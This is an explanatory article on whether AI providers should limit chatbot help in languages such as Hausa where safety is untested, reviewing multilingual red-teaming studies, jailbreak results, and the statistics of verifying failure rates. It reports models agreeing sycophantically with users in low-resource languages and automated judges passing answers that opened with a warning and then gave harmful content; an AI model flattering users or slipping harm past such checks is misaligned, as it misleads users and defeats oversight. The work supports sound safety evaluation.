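# Whether to limit an AI model's help in languages where its safety cannot be checked

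## The choice a provider faces when it cannot test a language

The AI language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold a conversation in far more languages than their makers check for safety. Providers, the companies that offer these models to the public, therefore have to decide what a model should do in a language where nobody has measured how often it gives harmful answers. They could let it answer as it does in English, or withhold some or all of its help.

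In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mother in northern Nigeria has a feverish child and some malaria tablets, and she asks a chatbot in Hausa how many to give. It replies in fluent Hausa. The provider employs safety reviewers for English and a dozen other languages, but none for Hausa. Nobody at the company knows whether the dose is right, or whether the chatbot would have told her to take the child to a hospital if she had added that the child could no longer drink.

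In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) gave six models matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One question described a child with malaria who was unable to drink, a danger sign that calls for urgent referral. Five small models that can run on a local computer without internet did well in English and badly in Hausa. The sixth, a leading commercial model, did well in both. A provider that has not run such a test does not know whether its model's performance in English carries over to the untested language.

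### How a model learns a language nobody prepared it for

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up grammar and facts. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out that many supposedly monolingual datasets contain other languages, so most models get some training in many languages by default. A model can therefore learn some Hausa without anyone deciding that it should. They also note that the French company Mistral claims support for only a handful of languages, yet multilingual users rely heavily on its models.

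The later stages are deliberate and cover fewer languages. Outsiders can see how many fewer for Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, because its makers publish nearly everything about it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that pre-training used text in 1,811 languages. Post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations to behave as an assistant, covered 149. Their multilingual safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) covered 12, not including Hausa. They acknowledge that their safety testing did not cover all the languages they trained on.

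The next version did not close the gap. For *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) included about 16,000 refusal-style safety examples among 3.7 million fine-tuning examples and left most of the safety work to a later training stage. They measured unprompted toxic output in English and used one multilingual test for other languages.

Other developers tend to publish less, so the comparison is rough. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models with technical reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but the reports for only five described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in several languages.

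### What the safeguards do and what they need

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful answers. Providers rely on safety training, filters and monitoring, and increasingly use automated judges to check whether these work.

In safety training, a model learns from harmful requests paired with good refusals, usually alongside harmless requests paired with useful answers, until its own replies follow the pattern. Training in a given language requires examples that fluent speakers have written or at least corrected. For *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 examples from English into Hausa, and human editors then corrected 3,000 of them for fluency, meaning, register and local setting. The check on meaning mattered because machine translation had softened the harmful wording, which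 spoils an example meant to show what harm looks like.

Even then the results were mixed. After a first round of training on the 3,000 corrected examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5 percent of harmless Hausa requests, up from 9.6 percent before. After training on all 10,000 examples, it wrongly refused 24.5 percent. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal, and it can affect people such as a mother asking about a drug dose.

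It would be much cheaper if safety training in English carried over by itself. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of this inside small open models. When such a model reads a harmful English request, its internal state shifts in a direction that researchers associate with refusing. Oppong and colleagues computed this shift, *r*(English), as the average internal state for harmful requests minus the average for safe ones. They computed the same difference, *r*(language), for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and then asked how much of the English shift reappeared:

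$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r(\text{English}) \cdot r(\text{language})}{r(\text{English}) \cdot r(\text{English})}$$

A share of 100 percent would mean that harmful requests in a language push the model towards refusal as strongly as in English. For nearly every pairing of model and language, the share was below 10 percent. Swahili reached 27 percent in Meta's Llama, while Hausa stayed under 1 percent in Llama, Mistral and Qwen and was mostly negative. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and the share measures their internal states rather than how often they give harmful answers. Earlier studies had found that English safety training carries over to other languages, though according to Oppong and colleagues this was mostly with literal translations and in languages with more data. A provider could reasonably hope for some transfer in Hausa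 but has no grounds to count on it.

Filters are separate models that read a request or a draft answer and block it if it looks dangerous. They can miss harmful text and block harmless text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Without Hausa examples of both harmful and harmless requests, a provider can only guess at a sensible margin for Hausa. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that filters tuned to English overlook harm expressed in local idiom and block innocent text that resembles an English template for harm.

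An automated judge is a model that decides, in place of a human reviewer, whether another model's answer is harmful. Providers use such judges because people cannot grade hundreds of thousands of answers. But the judge has to understand the language well, and somebody has to check its verdicts against those of fluent speakers. Peppin and colleagues expect judges to be less reliable in languages with little data, which are also the languages where human reviewers are hardest to find.

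Monitoring begins after release. Software looks for patterns of misuse, users report bad answers, and staff read the flagged conversations. To monitor conversations in Hausa, the provider needs someone who can read them, and Hausa speakers need a complaint process they can use. Monitoring also tends to find a bad answer only after someone has received it.

Much of this machinery is built around requests that a model should refuse. But the mother needs an answer, and the danger is that she gets one that is fluent, confident and wrong. Oladimeji and colleagues point out that a test that counts refusals cannot detect this failure. For medical questions, a provider needs reviewers who can check the Hausa answer against treatment guidelines, and fewer people can do that than can speak Hausa.

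### How many languages and how many people

Ethnologue, the best-known catalogue of languages, counts 7,164 in use in *How many languages are there in the world?* Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that data is easily available for around 1,500 of them. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages. Of the three that Oladimeji and colleagues review, XSafety covers 10, and IndicSafe and LinguaSafe each cover 12.

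According to Ethnologue, 23 of the world's 7,164 languages account for more than half its population, and roughly 40 percent of all languages are endangered. The World Economic Forum (2018), using Ethnologue's data, counted more than 1,000 languages with 100 to 999 speakers and 114 with nine or fewer.

Only some of the world's 7,000 languages pose this problem, mainly those with millions of speakers, enough text for a model to sound fluent, and almost no safety data. The smallest languages have so little text online that a model can hardly speak them, so there is little to restrict. A provider that properly tested the 23 largest languages would reach about half of humanity.

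Researchers call many of these languages "low-resource", meaning that they have little digital text and few labelled examples for training or testing a model. The term misleads people, because a low-resource language can have many speakers. Javanese, one of Lucas and colleagues' examples, has 83 million. Hausa has about 94 million by a count that includes second-language speakers, and Lemofouet and colleagues put the number above 200 million. Which languages have resources depends only loosely on population. Peppin and colleagues explain that it depends on who had computers, money and research institutions early on.

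Safety research has the same skew. Lucas and colleagues systematically reviewed 207 studies and found 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Even large, well-documented languages get little attention. In the safety papers from 2020 to 2024 that Yong and colleagues surveyed, English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language.

### Untested is not the same as unsafe

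The failure rate is the share of answers, for a stated kind of request, that are harmful. A language is verified when somebody has tested the model in it well enough to put a trustworthy upper limit on that rate. People who argue about restrictions often run together three situations that call for different responses:

- Testers have verified the language and the upper limit is acceptably low. The model is safe in that language, for that kind of request.
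- Testers have found too many harmful answers. The small models in the Hausa medical study belong here, with about a quarter of their Hausa answers harmful even on the more lenient count.
- Nobody has tested the language adequately. The model may be safe or unsafe.

The provider has little to decide in the first situation, and in the second it has a known defect to repair. The choice is hard in the third, which includes languages where the tests were too small as well as languages nobody has tested. The leading model in the study by Oladimeji and colleagues gave no harmful answers in Hausa, but it answered fewer than twelve Hausa questions. A model that gave harmful answers to one question in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of giving none in twelve questions.

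A test can also measure the wrong thing. Lemofouet and colleagues tested a model before giving it any Hausa safety training, and it refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts. Their automated judge rated 96.2 percent of those refusals as low in quality, and on 200 harmless prompts the model was unhelpful about three-quarters of the time. Often it had failed to engage with the Hausa at all. Its Hausa was too weak for it to say anything harmful or useful. The perfect score doesn't show that the next version will be safe, because that version may write good Hausa without any better safety training.

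### The four options

For a language in the third situation, a provider can

1. serve the language fully, with everything the model does in English;
2. serve it with restrictions, for instance by helping with letters and homework but declining to give drug doses;
3. withhold the model from the language, so that it replies only that it is unavailable;
4. delay the release for everyone until the tests are done.

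Full service is the default, because the model can already answer in Hausa. Calling a language "unsupported" in the documentation does not change this if the model still answers in it, and Peppin and colleagues observe that developers generally do not list their supported languages. Restricting or withholding service takes work and depends on language identification software, which determines what language a text is in. When that software makes a mistake, the restriction is misapplied. Delaying release treats speakers of all languages alike, but it makes English speakers wait for tests in other languages. It can work only for a fixed list of languages, since a provider that waited to test all 7,164 would never release anything.

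One argument for restricting the model is that the mother cannot judge its answer herself, which is why she is asking, and the answer sounds as confident in Hausa as it would in English. The provider knows that nobody has checked the model in Hausa. It thought testing was necessary before offering the model to English speakers, and a child in Kano is no less fragile than one in London. Misuse is another reason. If safeguards against, say, help with building a weapon are weak in Hausa, anyone can exploit the weakness, and the victims could live anywhere. Restricting only such requests would take very little away from ordinary Hausa speakers.

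However, the model may well be fine in Hausa, and the child has a fever whether or not it helps. If a leading model turns the mother away, she may find a nurse, or she may find one of the small free models that did so badly in the Hausa test. In the second case, the provider would have replaced an unknown risk with a known and worse one. The need is large. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that a text-message service for patients of public maternity clinics in Kenya went from fewer than 100 questions a day to 15,000. The service's AI software identifies women who may need immediate care. The health organisation that runs it began with nurses answering each question and introduced the software over several years, so the example is better evidence of demand than of what an unsupervised chatbot would do.

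Restrictions also affect people who already benefit less from the technology. These restrictions may be slow to end, because a provider with no Hausa users has little commercial reason to hire Hausa reviewers. Offering full service would not guarantee that the provider hires them either. Lucas and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in such languages unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement.

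## Finding out whether safety in a language can be verified

Suppose the provider wants to show that fewer than 1 percent of its model's answers to a certain kind of request in Hausa are harmful. It has to define the harm, write prompts, collect the model's answers, have someone judge them, correct for the judge's mistakes and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Paying to run the model is easier than finding qualified reviewers. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs and colleagues (2024) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found some of them still vulnerable in low-resource languages. The fees for running the models came to $134.54.

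### Building the test

A definition of harm has to be precise enough for two reviewers to apply it the same way. For the mother's malaria question, the provider could count an answer as harmful if it gives a dose outside the treatment guidelines or fails to send a child with a danger sign to hospital. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) has a separate rule for each kind of harm. A reply to a request for dangerous instructions counted as harmful if it contained steps someone could act on. A reply about politics counted if it invented statements by real politicians. Two native speakers scored each answer, and a third person settled their disagreements.

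The definition can also depend on the country. In the joint testing exercise described below, Canadian reviewers found that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The stakes are higher with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that an answer which poses little risk in most places may really help an attacker in a country with few controls on biological materials. The Forum wants testers of such risks to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. This requires reviewers with both native fluency and expertise in a field such as biology, and few people have both.

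Translating an English test is a quick way to get prompts, but the translations are often faulty. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, an established safety test. Forty were poor or unintelligible, and another 66 had noticeable problems. One Bengali translation turned a question about selling illegal drugs into one about selling medicine. If a model answers such a prompt, the test may wrongly record a safety failure.

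Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in the English original. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) started instead from situations particular to each country, and paid native speakers checked them. But a language model wrote the situations in English, and software translated the prompts into ten African languages before reviewers corrected them.

Another approach is to ask people from a region to look for failures. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, organised such an exercise for the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that more than 350 participants from nine countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. A search like this can find harms that no translated list contains, but it doesn't give a failure rate for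 ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. Most of the tests below have the same limitation, since they measure how a model handles requests written to be harmful.

The provider should give the model each prompt several times. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages, where a model might refuse a request once and comply the next time.

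The provider also has to decide whether to test the bare model or the whole product with its filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether the model or the filters are responsible when safety is worse outside English, and it recommends testing them separately because they need different fixes. Filters can be at fault. On African-language prompts from Azime and colleagues, nearly half of the specialised filter models scored 53 or lower out of 100 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

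### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose the model answers *n* prompts and the reviewers find nothing harmful. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely. By convention, the 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean result has dropped to 5 percent:

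$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three in statistics, a provider that checks 300 answers and finds none harmful can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If one of the 300 is harmful, that limit rises to about 1.6 percent. To state that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the provider needs 3,000 answers with none harmful.

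The limit holds only for requests like those in the test. A clean result on malaria questions does not show that the model's answers about pregnancy are safe. Repeating a prompt ten times shows how consistently the model answers it, but asking 300 prompts ten times each is still much closer to running 300 tests than 3,000.

The rule also assumes that whoever judges the answers catches every harmful one. If the judge catches only half, the 1 percent limit applies only to detected failures, and the same 300 clean answers show only that the true rate is below 2 percent. The provider would need 600 clean answers to bring that limit back to 1 percent. In general, the limit is 3/*n* divided by the share of failures that the judge catches.

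### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Judges also raise false alarms, and these push the other way. To correct for both kinds of error, the provider needs four quantities:

- *p* is the true failure rate, which it wants to know.
- *q* is the share of answers that the judge flags as harmful.
- *Se*, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers that it flags.
- *Sp*, the judge's specificity, is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone.

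The flagged answers are a mixture of harmful ones that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated judge flags 40 of 1,000 Hausa answers, so *q* is 0.04, and that its sensitivity is 0.60. If its specificity is 0.96, it wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless answers, which is enough to account for all 40 flags, and the estimated failure rate is 0 percent. If its specificity is 0.98, the fraction is 0.02 divided by 0.58, and the estimate is 3.4 percent. About 34 of the 1,000 answers would then be harmful. The judge would have caught about 21 of them, and the other 19 flags would be false alarms.

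So a difference of two percentage points in the judge's specificity can determine whether a model appears to have no detectable problem or to give a harmful answer about once in every 29 requests. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, fluent speakers would have to grade roughly 1,100 harmless answers. Measuring the sensitivity takes more work because it requires harmful answers, which are rare. If 3 percent of answers are harmful, reviewers would have to read more than 3,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones.

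In practice, "cannot be verified" means that a provider can have a model, a thousand answers and an automated judge, and still not know whether the failure rate is 0 or 3.4 percent, because nobody has measured the judge's accuracy in that language. If the provider had reviewers who could read the thousands of Hausa answers needed to calibrate the judge, they could have graded the original thousand instead. Calibrating a judge is worthwhile when the provider plans to test many times. For a single test in a new language, it is usually better for reviewers to grade the answers directly.

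### The joint testing exercise

The best public evidence on how far automated judges agree with people comes from a joint government exercise. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced the exercise in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, so the models it tested are now old. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

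The participants tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported the results anonymously as Model A and Model B. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English test had 699 prompts, and the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts for the other nine languages, some of which got only part of the test. A third model judged the answers, then reviewers at the participating institutes judged them, and the reviewers' judgment counted when the two disagreed.

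An answer was acceptable if it was both safe and relevant, so the acceptable rate is not exactly 100 percent minus the failure rate. On average, 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable. The rates for most other languages were slightly lower than for English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate.

The kind of harm made a large difference:

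- Both models did worst on jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get a model to override its instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers from at least one of the models were acceptable.
- They did best on intellectual property in most languages.
- On privacy, English did worse than other languages. It was about 8 points below the best of them for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B.
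- Violent and non-violent crime made up the other two categories.

The choice of model can make a large difference. In Kiswahili, for example, the two models' acceptability rates differed by up to 31 points in some categories.

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of Telugu, 10.6 percent of Mandarin, 8.9 percent of Farsi, 8.3 percent of French and 6.7 percent of Korean. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. A judge that makes this error has low sensitivity, and a provider that relied on it would underestimate how often its model fails. In Japanese, the disagreement was also larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

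The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 5 percent of answers or fewer in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, Kiswahili is in this group and Japanese is at the other end, although Japanese has far more text and labelled data. The Cantonese test left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages, and this explains its low figure. There is no such explanation for Kiswahili, and chance may have played a part. Most languages had few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again, and the results come from a single run. Still, a provider can't assume that the amount of text in a language shows how good a judge is in that language.

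### Other checks on automated judges

A disagreement rate combines missed harm and false alarms, but the correction needs a separate figure for each. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) come closer to providing these in *IndicSafe*. They used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages, then audited 400 of them by hand. Among those 400, GPT-4o had passed 33 unsafe answers as safe and flagged 15 harmless ones as unsafe.

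These numbers are shares of all 400 answers, and converting them to sensitivity and specificity requires knowing how many of the answers were unsafe. If, as a rough guess, the judge flagged the same share of these answers as of the whole collection (18.7 percent, or about 75 answers), then 60 of its flags were right and 93 answers were unsafe in all. Its sensitivity was then about 0.65 and its specificity about 0.95. These values are close to those of the invented judge above, which could not distinguish 0 from 3.4 percent.

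The judge's error rates also vary with the model being tested. The judge flagged only 0.98 percent of the answers from xAI's model Grok-3, which would be impossible if it raised false alarms on 5 percent of that model's harmless answers. The provider therefore has to measure the judge's error rates on its own model's answers, in the language concerned.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two human evaluators on 300 answers, 30 per language, and found between 93 and 97 percent agreement. Agreement was perfect in Swahili, but by the rule of three, even 30 matches out of 30 are consistent with a true disagreement rate of almost 10 percent. The check is weakest in the languages where it matters most, because native speakers assessed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, while the evaluators relied on Google Translate for other languages, including Swahili and Javanese.

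They also replaced the judge with two others. The measured failure rate for one DeepSeek model was about 2.8 percent with the original judge, 1.95 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.6 percent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Differences of this size would hardly matter for a model that fails a quarter of the time, but the choice of judge can decide whether a model near a 1 or 2 percent limit passes.

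### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small, fast versions. Each model received MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations and 1.9 million answers.

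A plain failure rate mixes up several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the language may be hard for all models, or a few prompts may have gone wrong in translation. To separate them, they borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates. In an exam, the chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the candidate is a model configuration *j*, the question is a prompt *i* in a language *L*, and a safe response is a right answer:

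$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols stand for the separate causes:

- *θ* is how safe the model is in general.
- *δ* is how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English.
- *β* is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
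- *γ* is how much harder the language makes things for every model.
- *τ* is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language.
- *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero there.

Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Since the configurations are variants of only 16 models, it is fairer to count by model, and 6 of the 16 were least safe in English.

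The reversal is clearest for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of prompts in English, 15.4 percent in Javanese, 14.7 percent in Swahili and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok understood less outside English. Only about 2 percent of the answers in these four languages showed a failure to understand, and removing them changed the rates of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point.

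The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence. Its configurations failed on nine or ten of 315 prompts, about 3 percent, so a few borderline verdicts could change which language ranks last. A repeat with a second test, XSafety, also found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. However, eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight from OpenAI had joined it. The reversal seems real, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts. Nobody has yet explained why it happens.

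### South Asian and African languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts on topics such as caste, religion and health rumours, a quarter of them harmless, and had native speakers translate them into 12 languages. Ten models answered the prompts, and a judge sorted each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The models tended to do better in Hindi and Marathi, and to refuse or give unclear answers more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

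They found that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because a switch from a safe answer to a refusal counts as disagreement, although neither is harmful. All 12 labels also have to match, which would happen only about 12 percent of the time even if each language had an independent 84 percent chance of getting the usual label.

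The share of answers rated unsafe varied far more between models than between languages. The judge rated 1 percent of Grok-3's answers unsafe, 2.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's, 20.7 percent of GPT-4o Mini's and 49.5 percent of those from Qwen 1.5, a small older model. Part of this spread arises because the judge's instructions counted factually wrong answers as unsafe, and a model with poor Odia gets many facts wrong.

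Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English, but only 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. This is weak evidence because the study used only 14 prompts per language, so each one moves the rate by 7 points. The prompts in the four West African languages were also framed differently from the English ones. The software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have counted a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

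The study by Anyanwu and colleagues is more careful. They wrote 400 harmful prompts in English, had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and gave them to six models. Native speakers graded a sample of 2,160 answers, about 120 per model and language, for harm and for whether the model had understood the prompt. GPT-4o Mini's answers were harmful 18 percent of the time in English and 41 percent in Yoruba. Qwen3 32B's rate fell from 13 percent to 1 percent, but it understood only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts, so the drop doesn't show that the model is safer in Yoruba.

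The comprehension score is rough. It gives GPT-4o Mini only 50 percent in English, which is hard to believe, and reviewers may have scored some refusals as failures to understand. But Qwen3's result in Yoruba is consistent with the perfect refusal record that Lemofouet and colleagues found in a model with weak Hausa. A provider should therefore always report how often the model understood the request alongside how often it gave a harmful answer.

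Azime and colleagues tested more recent models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An automated judge scored how safely each model handled the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7 in the African languages and scored 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another OpenAI model, and judges can give higher scores to models from their own family, so Luna's lead may be somewhat inflated. That bias would not explain why Luna's scores in English and the African languages are so close.

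### Why the results differ

The table compares some of these results. A lower figure is better for harmful answers, and a higher figure is better for the other two measures.

| Source | Model | Measure | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Safety score | 98.8 | 96.7 (average of ten) |
| Azime and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Safety score | 76.0 | 32.2 (average of ten) |
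| Anyanwu and colleagues | GPT-4o Mini | Harmful answers | 18% | 41% (Yoruba) |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Harmful answers | 13% | 6% (Yoruba) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grok, 16 configurations | Harmful answers | 22.0% | 12.3% (Bengali) |
| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refusals | about 90% | about 55% (Yoruba) |

The model itself probably matters most. Each of the first three studies tested all its models with the same prompts, translations and kinds of harm, and judged the answers by the same method, so only the models can account for the differences between their results. The gap between English and the African languages was 2 points for one of the models that Azime and colleagues tested and 44 for another. In Yoruba, harmful answers more than doubled for GPT-4o Mini and did not increase for Gemini. The newest and strongest model in the table also has the smallest gap,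 but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

Results also depend on what the testers counted. The two Gemini rows cover different versions of the model, and one measures refusals while the other measures harmful answers, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. A model that doesn't refuse a request can still give a harmless answer. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, Gemini's refusals also fell, from 69 percent in English to 55 percent in Yoruba, but its harmful answers did not increase.

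Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in *τ*, the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme values, so they can distort the results for single prompts, but they are unlikely to reverse the result for a whole language. Cultural distance may explain some of the remaining variation. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

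A comparison can come out the other way for a different kind of harm, as it did for privacy in the joint exercise. In the ten languages Zhang and colleagues studied, the prompts that became much harder outside English tended to concern physical matters such as theft and weapons. But in Nigerian Pidgin, Anyanwu and colleagues found that models failed most often on cultural stereotypes, where 44 percent of answers were harmful. This is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down by language and type of harm instead of giving a single overall score. A provider considering restricting only medical or weapons questions needs the failure rate for those questions.

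Judges' errors matter mainly when differences in score are small. For the safest models, scores in English and other languages differ by only one or two points, a gap that judges' errors could easily explain. Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half its score, which these errors cannot explain.

### Languages outside the tests

When none of these studies covers a language, a provider may want to estimate the failure rate in that language from results in others. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea by leaving out one language, fitting their statistical model to the other nine and predicting which answers in the missing language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the model ranked them correctly 87.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 70 percent for predictions based only on each configuration's overall failure rate.

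A model that is unsafe in nine languages will probably be unsafe in the tenth, and prompts that cause trouble in nine will probably cause trouble there too. But the prediction was exactly as good without *τ*. Failures peculiar to one prompt in one language went undetected until someone tested that language, and they were most common in Javanese and Swahili. Also, a correct ranking of answers by risk doesn't show whether 1 percent or 10 percent of them are harmful.

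Passing safety tests in many languages is also weak evidence that a model is safe in the rest. Suppose a provider tests ten languages thoroughly and its model passes in all of them. If the ten were a random sample of the languages the model speaks, the reasoning behind the rule of three would apply to languages as it does to answers, and the model could still fail in up to 26 percent of its languages. In practice the evidence is weaker, because testers choose languages for which they can find data and reviewers, and a model is likely to do well in those languages.

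The studies allow an informed guess. A leading model that writes the language fluently is more likely to have a small safety gap from English than a large one. With a small or old model, the provider should expect serious safety problems, or answers too poor to be harmful or useful. The provider can consider this guess when deciding on restrictions, but the guess doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate that limit, the provider needs to test the model with prompts in the language and have fluent speakers review the answers.

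## Weighing harm prevented against help withdrawn

A provider with only a rough estimate of the failure rate still has to decide whether its model should answer. It has to compare the harm a restriction would prevent with the help it would take away. The comparison depends partly on who would be harmed.

### Who bears the harm

Some harmful answers hurt the person who asked, or their family. If the mother in northern Nigeria is told the wrong malaria dose, her child suffers. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani point out that a chatbot may advise a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, which sounds sensible but could lead to arrest or deportation.

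A model can also harm people by agreeing with them when they are wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, paired each prompt with two ready-made replies, one that went along with the user's opinion and one that didn't, and calculated which reply each of six fairly small open models was more likely to produce in 38 languages. All six leaned towards agreement more often in five languages that hardly appear in assistant training, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in major languages. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36 for Sarvam-M, and was about as wide on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. The models didn't write these replies themselves, so the study shows a tendency but doesn't measure how often real users get such answers.

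Other answers hurt people around the speaker, for example by helping someone harass a neighbour or stir up hatred against a minority. In March 2026, during the Iran war, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, put eight prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that the Persian answers often hedged on or partly accepted antisemitic claims that the English answers rejected. Eight prompts are too few to give a general failure rate, but the results show a harm that falls mainly on people other than the user.

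Help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack could hurt people anywhere. An attacker doesn't have to speak Hausa to exploit weak safeguards in Hausa, because translation software is free. Peppin and colleagues distinguish this deliberate exploitation from the accidental exposure of ordinary users to harmful answers. If a provider restricts help in Hausa to stop attackers, Hausa speakers lose that help even if none of the attackers speak Hausa.

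### The break-even rule

Suppose that a useful answer is worth 1 and a harmful one costs 40. These figures are invented, like the others in this calculation. If a share *p* of answers is harmful and the rest are useful, the average answer is worth

$$(1-p) - 40p = 1 - 41p$$

If giving no answer is worth 0, serving the language is worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{1}{41} \approx 2.4\%$$

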